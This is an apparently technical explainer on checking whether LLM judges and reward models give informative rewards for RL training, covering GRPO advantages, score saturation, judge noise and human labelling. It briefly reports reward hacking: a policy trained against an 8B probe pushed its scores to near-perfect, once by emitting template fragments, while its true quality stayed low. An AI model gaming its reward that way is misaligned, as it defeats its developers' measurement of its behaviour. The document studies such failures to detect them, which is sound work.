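Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the ground truth in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts for which the pairs were on-policy, meaning that Pythia had written the responses. The other pairs came from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed but their order unchanged. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variance would measure the separation between responses and not the choice of units.

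| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Fitted, 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Fitted, 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Fitted, 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Fitted, 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
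| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the squeezed model, which was accurate on every pair, raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a fitted reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on that score directly. After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on Pythia's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.940, for an average of variance and accuracy.

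These correlations come from only six reward models. By the usual approximation, the correlation of 0.834 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.98, and the corresponding rank correlation, 0.714, isn't significant at the 5% level. In the five fitted models, variance and on-policy accuracy also rise together, so the correlation within that group can't separate their effects. The squeezed model is better evidence, because Razin and colleagues changed the separation between its scores without changing their order.

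The advantage of the high-variance models was also temporary. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the fitted models, and could fall because of reward hacking. The accurate models reached a given level of true reward while moving less from the initial policy. High variance isn't enough if the reward model is inaccurate. In a further experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate but gave the highest variance for every starting policy. Its own scores accordingly rose the most, but the ground-truth reward didn't rise to match.

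### What GRPO does with tiny differences

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. As Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains, GRPO dispenses with that network by sampling a group of responses to each prompt and comparing each response with the group's average. If the scores in a group are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of response $i$ is

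$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

and the update makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Some descriptions omit it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, note that the formula is then undefined for a group with equal scores, and follow the usual convention of setting the advantages to zero.

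The division by $\sigma$ matters a great deal for a saturated scorer, as three groups of four responses show:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Distance from the mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.007 | −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.212 | −0.30, 0, 0, 0.30 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

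The first group provides no training signal. The second group's scores span 0.02 points and the third's span 0.6, but both groups have the same effect on the policy. The size of the differences matters only when $\sigma$ is so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator, as *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out. In the code Verma prints, $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, so even a spread of 0.0005 would give almost full-sized advantages.

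This limits how far the variance theorem applies. Its reward enters the gradient at its original size, and the Pythia experiment used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If a scorer shrank all its scores by the same factor, RLOO's updates would shrink with them and GRPO's would not. (Razin and colleagues also used GRPO, in some of their runs with public reward models.)

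With pass-or-fail rewards, the training signal still depends partly on the variance after dividing by the standard deviation, because the spread of the scores is tied to how the group splits. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible GRPO gradient for a prompt is then proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise finds the strongest signal in groups that split evenly. In a group of eight with four passes and four failures, every advantage has size 1. With seven passes and one failure, the failure gets −2.65 and each pass gets 0.38, for an average size of 0.66. The uneven group's average size is therefore 66% of the even group's, but it would be 44% without the division, which is why Verma warns that the division makes nearly unanimous groups "louder".

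Full-sized advantages are useful only if the order of the scores is informative. The noisy judge from the earlier example scores a response of quality 5 above one of quality 4 only about 56% of the time. In a group of two, GRPO gives +1 to the higher score and −1 to the lower one, however small the gap. The better response therefore receives an average advantage of about 0.13. For responses of quality 0 and 1, that average is almost exactly 1. The updates are equally large for both pairs, but most of the update is random when the scorer is saturated.

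*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* offers some evidence that this is harmful in practice. Its method excludes a group from the policy's update if the scores barely differ or mostly tie. Putting those groups back lowered the trained policy's average over eight benchmarks from 73.0 to 70.8. Groups whose scores all tie have zero advantages either way, so the drop presumably came mainly from groups with small differences. Excluding only exact ties would leave those groups in. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control, includes random scores as a control condition. These almost always make the rewards in a group differ, so the filter keeps groups it would otherwise discard, although the added variation contains no information.

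### The larger judge that trained the weaker policy

Xie and colleagues used GRPO to compare judges as reward sources, and many of their results are the kind developers would want to attribute to saturation. Four of the judges were probes. A probe runs a frozen language model on the response and one rubric criterion, then feeds the model's internal activations to a linear classifier, which returns a probability that the response meets the criterion. GPT-4o provided the labels used to train the classifiers. The fifth judge, called generative, wrote out a verdict for each criterion.

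Before training any policies, Xie and colleagues tested the judges on a fixed bank of responses to science questions. They measured each judge's agreement with GPT-4o by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "satisfied" and "not satisfied" verdicts. The F1 for a verdict combines how often GPT-4o agrees when the judge gives that verdict with how often the judge agrees when GPT-4o gives it. GPT-4o later scored the trained policies on 100 reserved prompts.

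| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed responses | Trained policy's score (95% interval) | Average spread within groups, step 800 | Groups with all scores above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490–0.631) | – | – |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514–0.659) | – | – |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432–0.575) | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
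| 8B generative | 0.609 | 0.594 (0.523–0.662) | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on the fixed responses but produced the weakest policy. Its policy scored 0.137 below the 1.7B probe's. That gap is more than twice its standard error, which is about 0.05 assuming the two intervals are independent, so chance in the choice of evaluation prompts is unlikely to explain it. But the intervals don't include variation between training runs, and Xie and colleagues ran each judge with a single random seed. The 1.7B probe's policy scored 0.049 above the generative judge's, which is about one standard error, so those two judges may produce equally good policies.

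Xie and colleagues suggest saturation as a possible explanation, since it would leave GRPO with less variation to learn from. At step 800, when they compared the policies, the 8B probe's average reward rounded to 1.000. Every response in the eight groups they examined scored above 0.95. But eight groups of four make only 32 responses per judge, and the run used eight prompts at every step, so the sample is the size of one of the 800 training batches.

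The timing is a bigger problem, because by step 800 each judge was scoring a policy that had already trained against it for 800 steps. The 8B probe's scores may have been flat from the start and so taught the policy little, or they may have become flat only as the policy learned to score well. The policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.506, which favours the second explanation, at least in part, because that rise would be surprising if the reward had contained almost no information throughout. The policy appears to have hacked the reward until the probe's scores saturated. By the end, the probe was giving it nearly perfect scores, while GPT-4o scored it at about half. One of the policy's responses repeated stray fragments of the text that introduces an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o gave that response zero.

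The arithmetic of GRPO also counts against a simple version of the saturation account, because with the standard formula and a very small $\epsilon$, an average spread of 0.0005 doesn't by itself make the updates small. Such a small spread could still have stopped useful learning if many of the scores were exactly equal, or if the order of the rest was close to random, but the average doesn't show whether either was the case. More spread also didn't go with a better policy across the three judges with measurements. The generative judge had the widest spread, but its policy's score was in the middle.

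Xie and colleagues also fitted separate probes for the two halves of the comparison, using labels for 2,400 responses for the fixed-bank test and 500 for training. The 0.864 therefore comes from a scorer similar to the one that supplied the reward, but not the same one. A classifier fitted to fewer examples may be overconfident, which would push its probabilities towards 0 or 1 before the policy had learned anything.

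Scoring the common starting policy's responses with all five judges would help establish whether saturation came before training, because no judge could yet have influenced those responses. If the 8B probe's scores were already flat, saturation would be a plausible cause. Repeating the runs with several seeds would show whether the ranking of the judges is stable. The experiment is good evidence that agreement on fixed responses can fail to identify the best judge for training, but much weaker evidence about why. The gain from training with the 1.7B probe seems real. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, a member of the research team preferred its policy's response to the starting policy's on 72 and preferred the starting policy's on 6.

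### How spread disappears during training

A rubric that separates a weak policy's responses can fail to separate a strong policy's, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and each response meets each one independently with probability $q$. The standard deviation of the score is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/5}$, which falls from 0.22 at $q = 0.5$ to 0.13 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.04 at $q = 0.99$. The chance that all responses in a group of four get full marks is $q^{20}$, which is negligible at $q = 0.5$, 12% at $q = 0.9$ and 82% at $q = 0.99$.

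*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* measures this loss in a run that alternated between training a policy and training a rubric generator, with a fixed number of steps for each. On 100 fixed prompts, the share of groups with identical scores was 32% at step 200, stayed between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, and rose to 44% at step 1,000. The policy's average over five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000. More of the rubrics had a valid format at the end than at the start, so better-formed rubrics didn't guarantee more informative rewards.

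The paper's own method switches to training the rubric generator whenever the rewards saturate. With this method, the share of groups with identical scores didn't rise over the run, and averaged 24.5% across 32,653 groups. The average standard deviation within groups still fell, from 0.073 to 0.064. In 95.5% of the groups with identical scores, every response scored at least 0.8, and in only 2.2% did every response score 0.2 or less, as one would expect if the policy had outgrown the rubrics. Neither run kept its rubrics frozen throughout, so these figures don't measure how fast scores lose their spread under a fixed rubric. That loss would probably be faster.

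The policy can also contribute to the loss of reward spread by becoming more predictable. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, which trains agents to operate phone apps, reports that the share of groups with little or no reward spread tended to rise during ordinary GRPO training. The paper attributes this to coarse rewards combined with a policy that increasingly did the same thing on every attempt at a prompt, so that it always succeeded on some prompts and always failed on others.

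### A run that learned from a minority of its steps

A large share of unanimous groups doesn't prove that learning has stopped. In one run Verma describes, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics. The reward and the loss were both zero in 70% of the steps, and Verma had already written the order to stop the run, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps. In an earlier run, on a task that the model could never do, it learned nothing. The reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps, so there was no success to reinforce.

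The number of useful groups may matter more than their share. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) predicts whether a run will succeed by adding up, across all its groups, the chance that each contains the kind of success training needs to reinforce. For one rare behaviour, the total under the original budget was too small for any run to succeed. The same calculation predicted that about half the runs would succeed with four times the budget, and most with eight times. On this account, a long run with 70% empty steps can do better than a short run with a much smaller share of them.

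Verma's case is one practitioner's account of one run, and it differs from saturation because the scores were correct. A program checked the answers. It correctly gave zero to every answer in the unanimous groups and correctly separated right answers from wrong ones in the mixed groups. A saturated judge's unanimous groups may contain differences it missed, and its mixed groups may be mixed only because it made mistakes.

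The judge with sensitivity 0.40 and specificity 0.95 has both problems. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ pass-or-fail rewards is unanimous as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the pass rate. If policy A's 20% rate of harmful responses is the same on every prompt, 41% of its groups of four would be unanimous with perfect labels. The judge flags only 12% of its responses, so 60% of the groups are unanimous. A third of those flags penalise harmless responses, and that share would rise to more than half if training reduced the harmful rate to policy B's 10%. The reward would still favour safer behaviour on average, because the judge flags a harmful response eight times as often as a harmless one.

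That remaining advantage can vanish if the judge misses one kind of harm entirely. Suppose the earlier judge, which misses all subtle harm, is scoring a policy whose blatant harm has been trained away but which is still subtly harmful in 10% of its responses. The judge flags 5% of the harmless responses, which is 4.5% of the output. Every flag is a false alarm, and about 17% of groups of four still have unequal scores. GRPO gives those groups full-sized updates, so the run still looks active, but the reward slightly favours subtly harmful responses over harmless ones because the judge flags only harmless ones.

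## Checking that scores spread and separate known differences

A developer can look for many of these problems before training by scoring responses from the starting policy. This shows whether scores vary between responses. To check whether better responses get higher scores, the developer also needs responses whose relative quality is already known.

### Measuring the spread within prompts

The developer takes a sample of the training prompts, has the policy write several responses to each, and scores them with the same judge, instructions and scale that training will use. Responses from an existing dataset are a poor substitute, because a scorer's behaviour depends on who wrote the text. The 1.7B probe in Xie and colleagues' study agreed with GPT-4o at a macro-F1 of 0.835 on its usual test responses, but only 0.741 on responses from two unrelated models. The number of responses per prompt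 should match the group size in training. With the judge that flags 12% of policy A's responses, every response got the same verdict in 60% of groups of four, but this would happen in only 36% of groups of eight.

A histogram of all the scores shows any pile-up at a glance. Four numbers add detail, and each has a blind spot:

| Statistic | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share at the maximum | Responses with the highest possible score, as a share of all responses | A pile-up just below the maximum |
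| Within-prompt standard deviation | The standard deviation of each prompt's scores, averaged over prompts | Whether one outlier supplies most of the spread |
| Tie rate | Pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal scores, as a share of all such pairs | How far apart the untied scores are |
| Share of uniform groups | Prompts whose responses all have the same score | Groups whose scores are nearly equal |

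Suppose that eight responses to one prompt score 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once. The six equal scores produce ties in 15 of the 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 54%. The group is not uniform, and on a scale from 0 to 1 its share at the maximum is zero, although three quarters of the responses have the same score. The single 0 raises the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.26, which makes the spread look healthy. GRPO would give each of the six top responses an advantage of 0.47 and the zero an advantage of −2.56, so the update would mostly teach the policy to avoid one response.

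A score of zero should be checked before training, because some scoring code records a zero when it can't read the judge's output. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 30 of 210 responses had no readable score, including every response to two of the questions. The judge's accuracy was 0.928 on the responses it did score, but 0.795 if each failure counts as an error. The histogram should show these failures in a separate bar.

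A histogram that pools prompts can also mislead. If every response to one prompt scores 0.3 and every response to another scores 0.9, the histogram has two well-separated bars and the pooled standard deviation is 0.3. But the policy can't learn from either prompt, because the standard deviation within each prompt is zero.

What counts as a high tie rate depends on the scoring format. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several formats. They calculated the probability that two responses drawn from the whole pool have the same score. The reciprocal of that probability is the effective number of levels, which is how many levels a scorer would have if it used them all equally often and produced the same proportion of ties.

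| Format | Probability of a tie across the pool | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.50–0.58 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.24–0.30 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.10–0.14 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The 0-to-100 scale has twenty times as many grades as the 1-to-5 scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. The judges used 33 to 37 of its 101 values and put most of their scores on multiples of five. A yes-or-no judge can't have a pool-wide tie probability below 50%, so 50% is the best possible result for that format, though it would be very poor on a 0-to-100 scale. The judges always returned their most probable grade. Averaging the grades, weighted by their probabilities, would break most of the ties.

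Some common statistics conceal ties. Suppose the true order of three responses is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Kendall's $\tau_b$, a rank correlation that corrects for ties, is about 0.82. The uncorrected version, $\tau_a$, is 0.67, and a developer who picks the judge's favourite gets a only half the time. By $\tau_b$, accept-or-reject was the best format for two of the three judges, while on $\tau_a$ it came last of the three in the table for every judge. (Fewer ties need not mean better training, and Gondara and colleagues could not detect any ranking of the formats among the models they later trained.)

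### Why wide spread is not enough

*Judging What We Cannot Solve*, a study of judges for research-level mathematics, includes a case where score histograms would have been a poor guide to how well the judges separated correct from incorrect solutions. Each judge graded solutions from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, while Qwen3-235B's scores piled up near 10. The paper measured separation by AUC, which takes pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem and gives the share in which the correct one scores higher. Ties count half, so guessing gives 50%. The AUC was 69.5% for Qwen3-235B and 69.0% and 71.4% for the GPT-OSS judges.

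The judge whose scores piled up rated the expert's own solution above the average incorrect solution on 67% of problems, compared with 53% and 49% for the judges that used the whole scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* attributes the judges' trouble with these solutions to style, since the experts wrote tersely and language models tend to reward long, conventionally formatted answers. If so, some of the wide spread in the GPT-OSS judges' scores reflected presentation rather than correctness.

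Qwen3-235B probably looks better here because each score was an average of 64 runs. Averaging can separate a solution that usually gets a 10 from one that gets a 10 slightly less often. Most training set-ups can run the judge only once per solution, and many of those pairs would then tie. The result shows that a judge whose scores pile up can still retain information about quality, but not that a single call to it is enough.

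Scores can spread because responses differ in length, which is easy to check. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, Anand (2026) found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between length and score among responses to the same prompt. Length explained 13–17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. On a set of prompts with explicit length and format requirements, the correlation was −0.004. A positive correlation doesn't establish a bias, because longer answers may be better. To find out whether the scorer is biased, a developer can pad or reformat some responses without changing their content and score them again. If the scores rise, the scorer is rewarding presentation.

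A judge can also avoid saturation by scoring good answers too low. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, asked four judges to grade human-written reference answers from 1 to 5. With a plain prompt, Gemma 3 27B gave the reference answers to factual questions an average of 2.29. That leaves plenty of room at the top of the scale, but the datasets' makers treat these answers as correct. With other prompts, Gemma's scores were similar to the other judges' scores.

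### Measuring the judge's noise

Random error also widens the histogram. To measure it, the developer scores the same responses twice. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two scores of one response, the variance due to noise is

$$\sigma_e^2=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s_1-s_2)^2\big]$$

Suppose the within-prompt standard deviation is 0.10 and two scores of the same response have a root-mean-square difference of 0.12. The noise variance is then 0.0072 and the total variance is 0.0100, so noise accounts for 72% of the variance. The remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05. Averaging $k$ runs divides the noise variance by $k$ and does not change the remaining variance.

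Eight runs are often enough for a judge that uses the whole scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, the average of eight runs differed from the average of 64 by less than 5% of the range, or half a point on a ten-point scale. But if a judge's scores all lie between 9 and 10, an error of half a point would hide most of the differences. The noise has to be small compared with the spread of the judge's actual scores, not the length of the scale.

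A measured noise of zero may be an artefact. At temperature zero, a judge repeats its grade even when that grade is arbitrary. Caching can also make repeat scores identical. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeat scorings were initially byte-identical because the service handling the calls had returned stored answers. Without the identifiers attached to each answer, Anand would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

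Rescoring with the same instructions also misses the effect of their wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) handles this by giving the judge several variants of the prompt. In its model, the judge forms a noisy impression of a response and reports the score band into which the impression falls. For a response of quality $\theta$ and prompt variant $p$,

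$$P(\text{score}\ge k)=\sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta-\beta_{pk})\big)$$

where $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the judge becomes willing to give a score of $k$, and $1/\alpha_p$ is the scale of the noise. The model separates two faults that both make a scorer useless. If the threshold for the top score lies far below the quality of most responses, nearly all of them get full marks even when there is little noise, and stricter instructions might help. If the noise is large, the scores vary but their order is unreliable, and the developer needs more runs or another judge.

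A judge that compares two responses needs a different check, which is to show it the same response twice. Any preference can then only reflect position. In Gondara and colleagues' test, two judges declared a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of such comparisons. The third, Nemotron, declared a tie in only 42.3% and mostly favoured whichever copy came first, so it often picked a winner for reasons that had little to do with the responses.

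### The noise floor of a comparison

Rescoring the same responses measures only the judge's randomness. To include the policy's randomness too, the developer samples a second set of responses from the same policy and compares its scores with those of the first. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. The noise floor is the smallest difference between policies that can be distinguished from these gaps.

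In the running example, the judge flags 12.0% of policy A's responses and 8.5% of policy B's. With 200 responses in each set, two samples from policy A alone will differ by up to 6.4 percentage points 95% of the time, so sampling noise can easily hide the 3.5-point gap between the policies. With 1,000 in each set, the limit is 2.8 points. Because only 35% of a true difference shows up in this judge's scores, those limits correspond to true differences of about 18 and 8 points. The calculation assumes independent responses. If there are several per prompt, the developer should resample whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

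Anand measured noise floors for benchmarks that language models score. The study took 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations), had nine judges grade their responses from 0 to 5, and repeated every grading three times. This design makes it possible to divide the error in a system's average score into parts:

$$\sigma_\delta^2=\frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j}+\frac{1}{n_i}\Big(\sigma_{si}^2+\frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_j n_r}\Big)$$

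Here $n_i$, $n_j$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of prompts, judges and repeat runs. The variance $\sigma_{sj}^2$ arises because some judges favour some systems, $\sigma_{si}^2$ because some systems suit some prompts, and $\sigma_{sij}^2$ because a judge may favour a system only on particular prompts. The remaining variance, $\sigma_e^2$, is chiefly variation between runs. Prompt difficulty and judge leniency don't appear because they affect all systems equally and cancel in a comparison. The noise floor is $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$. A true difference of that size reaches significance only about half the time, so an 80% chance of detection requires a true difference 1.43 times the floor.

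The same parts give the share of the variation in measured averages that reflects real differences between systems. This share is $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\delta^2)$, where $\sigma_s^2$ is the true variance between systems and $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, it was 0.46 with 30 prompts and one judge, so more than half of the variation was error.

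Adding prompts doesn't reduce $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$, which doesn't depend on the number of prompts, $n_i$. If a judge's scores favor a system's style, a larger sample only measures that bias more precisely. With one judge, the floor on MT-Bench falls from 0.63 points at 30 prompts to 0.54 at 80, and Anand's estimates imply that it would never fall below about 0.47, however many prompts were added. A confidence interval that accounts only for the choice of prompts omits this variance, and in this study such intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Adding a second judge, preferably from another developer, is more useful than adding prompts.

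A low floor in points doesn't necessarily mean a sensitive measurement. A scorer that squeezed all its scores into a tenth of their range would have a floor one tenth as high and would detect nothing new. Anand therefore also expresses each floor as a multiple of the standard deviation between systems:

| Prompt set | Floor in points (30 prompts, one judge) | Floor in standard deviations between systems |
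|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 2.67 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 1.57 |
| Anand's own set | 1.24 | 1.77 |

AlpacaEval 2 has the lowest floor in points but the second highest relative to the differences it is meant to detect. Anand's own set consists of prompts on which systems scored differently in a preliminary test. It has the highest floor in points, yet it separates systems better than two of the three public sets.

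Many published improvements are smaller than these floors. Anand collected 60 improvements reported on point scales and converted them to a range of 0 to 5. The median improvement was 0.28 points, while the measured floors ran from 0.41 to 1.24, even with each benchmark's usual number of prompts. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's floor of 0.54.

The MT-Bench comparison is sounder, because most of the other improvements came from tests whose floors nobody has measured. Anand treats the pooled result as an upper bound on the problem. Even for MT-Bench, the floor depends on the set-up. The nine judges included one that Anand chose for its weakness and one outdated model, and the six current ones disagreed less about which systems were better. MT-Bench's own instructions, which include reference answers, also gave a somewhat lower floor than the study's generic ones.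 The 42 systems were varied, whereas published improvements often come from comparing a model with a modified version of itself. Two such models probably do well on the same prompts and with the same judges, which would lower the floor further. An improvement below the floor may well be real, but a single comparison showing such a small difference is weak evidence for it.

The usual test rarely gave false alarms. When Anand compared independent samples from the same system, it reported a difference only 2.5% of the time. Asking judges to choose the better of two responses, instead of grading each one, nearly eliminated their disagreements about systems, though this result comes from only 11 systems. Comparing responses in pairs also introduced a bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

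### Scoring a known difference

A scorer can pass all the checks on spread and noise and still measure the wrong thing. The direct test is to score responses already known to differ in quality and check whether the better ones get higher scores.

A base model and its tuned version are the easiest pair to obtain. If people clearly prefer the tuned model's responses, the scorer should rate them higher. But the two models' responses usually also differ in length, tone and formatting, so a scorer can pass this test by rewarding any of these.

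Deliberately worsened responses avoid that problem. The developer takes a good response and changes a number, deletes a necessary warning or reverses a conclusion, leaving the style alone. Questions with known answers provide a similar test without editing. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used questions from GPQA and AIME, two sets of hard science and mathematics problems, to label responses correct or incorrect without a judge. Its six stronger judges had AUCs of 0.907 to 0.934.

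Xie and colleagues built a larger bank of this kind, called PointRubric. For each of 1,042 prompts, it contains one response written to get full marks, one written to do badly, and two of intermediate or unpredictable quality. By GPT-4o's labels, all the full-mark responses score 10 and all the poor ones score 3 or less. Human labels for 100 responses matched GPT-4o's on 90.9% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and most of the disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. The bank is therefore a good test of whether a judge can detect large differences, but a less certain test for small ones.

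For harm, a developer can mix responses that people have labelled harmful and harmless in known proportions. The judge with sensitivity 0.40 and specificity 0.95 would give these results:

| Harmful share of the mixture | Expected flag rate | Chance of detecting a difference from the 0% mixture (1,000 responses each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00% | – |
| 5% | 6.75% | 38% |
| 10% | 8.50% | 88% |
| 20% | 12.00% | over 99.9% |

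The flag rate rises by 7 points while the true rate rises by 20, a slope of 0.35, which is the attenuation factor derived earlier. The flag rate at a true rate of 0% is the false alarm rate. The last column shows how large a change in harm must be for the planned comparison to detect it. With this judge and 1,000 responses per policy, a developer would usually miss the difference between a harmless policy and one that is harmful 5% of the time.

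Mixtures are an inefficient way to estimate the slope. When a judge scores responses one at a time, the flag rate changes linearly with the share of harmful responses, apart from sampling error, and the slope is the flag rate on harmful responses minus the flag rate on harmless ones. Scoring 500 of each gives an estimated slope of 0.35, with a margin of error of about 0.05. Fitting a line to the flag rates of four mixtures, each with 1,000 responses, gives a margin of about 0.11. Mixtures are more useful for trying out the whole comparison, and for judges that see several responses at once and may grade a response differently depending on the others shown with it.

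The estimate depends on which harmful responses are planted. The judge in the earlier example flags 80% of blatant harm, no subtle harm and 5% of harmless responses. If the planted responses are all blatant, the slope is 0.75 and the judge looks adequate. If half are subtle, the slope is 0.35. If all are subtle, it is −0.05, and adding harm to the mixture slightly lowers the flag rate. People who write or collect harmful responses tend to end up with obvious ones, while a policy trained against a judge is more likely to retain the harm that the judge misses.

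Evidence from ordinary quality scores supports this. Anand found that differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in MT-Bench scores across all 42 systems, and 2.8% across the ten most advanced. Neighbouring systems in the top ten were so close that a single judge would put them in the wrong order 45–49% of the time, which is close to chance. But Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, still separated the leading models fairly well. The two policies a developer wants to compare are often as close as those neighbouring systems.

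The planted differences should vary in size. A developer can worsen the same response slightly, moderately and badly, and record the smallest change that the scorer reliably notices. Harmful responses can be grouped by how obvious the harm is, with a separate slope for each group. The best test material is probably a pair of checkpoints from an earlier training run, provided that careful human labels have established which is better, because they differ in the ways that training produces. Detecting large differences is only a minimum requirement, so a scorer that fails to do so can be rejected without further tests.

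### An easy test or a saturated scorer

Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page describes a safety test in which a classifier judged 81 models' answers to 995 adversarial prompts. The page marks the test as saturated. High scores on such a test could mean that current models refuse these prompts, or that the classifier misses much of the harm in their answers. To find out which, one could run the same classifier on answers from a model known to comply with harmful requests. If the classifier flags those answers, it can recognise at least that sort of harm, and the prompts have probably become too easy. If it passes them, the problem is the classifier.

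Mehrabi and colleagues ran this kind of test on judges of translations and summaries. The judges' scores for human-written reference texts clustered near the top of a 1-to-5 scale. They then had three of the judges score real output from language models in African languages.

| Judge | Reference texts: mean (SD) | Model outputs: mean (SD) | Drop in mean, divided by typical SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 (0.68) | 3.68 (1.41) | 0.61 |
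| Qwen 32B | 4.42 (0.61) | 3.35 (1.03) | 1.26 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 (0.72) | 3.32 (1.18) | 1.01 |

All three judges gave the model outputs lower and more varied scores. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the reference scores were crowded because of the quality of the texts, not because the judges couldn't discriminate. The last column, calculated from their figures, supports this more strongly for the two Qwen judges than for Aya, whose scores for the model outputs were the most spread out but also overlapped most with its scores for the references. The references and outputs also came from different datasets, so some of the drop may be due to the material or the languages. Scoring good and weak responses to the same prompts would remove that doubt.

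A judge can pass this test and still be saturated on high-quality responses, because separating weak translations from professional ones is much easier than separating good ones from excellent ones. A developer whose policies are already good should therefore also add small errors to the best responses and score them again. If people notice the errors but the judge still gives top scores, the judge will miss that kind of error in good responses even if harder prompts restore some spread.

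## Checking agreement with human labels

A test with planted faults shows whether a scorer can detect those faults, but not how often it errs on a policy's own responses. To measure that, the developer has to compare the scorer's verdicts with human labels on a sample of those responses.

### Which responses to label, and how

The sample should contain responses from every policy in the planned comparison, because a judge's error rates can differ between policies, as they did in Fiedler's study. Error rates can also vary with difficulty, and a single pair of rates averages over easy and hard cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore fits separate rates to responses grouped by the judge's confidence.

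Responses from an existing dataset are a poor substitute for the policy's own, because a scorer can be much more accurate on the dataset, as one of Razin and colleagues' reward models was. Before training, the developer can only label responses from the starting policy. Training may move the policy towards the kinds of harm that the judge misses, so the developer needs new labels for the trained policies' responses. Dai and colleagues collected new labels in each of their three rounds of training, on responses from the model they were training at the time.

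Labellers shouldn't know which policy wrote a response or what verdict the judge gave it. Someone who expects the trained policy to be safer may label its borderline responses more leniently, which would make the judge's error rates seem to differ between the policies when they don't. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, the labeller worked from written rules and saw neither the judges' verdicts nor the model configuration. In *SHARD* (2026), annotators saw pairs of responses marked only A and B. Mixing the policies' responses in random order also helps, because a labeller's standards may drift over a long session.

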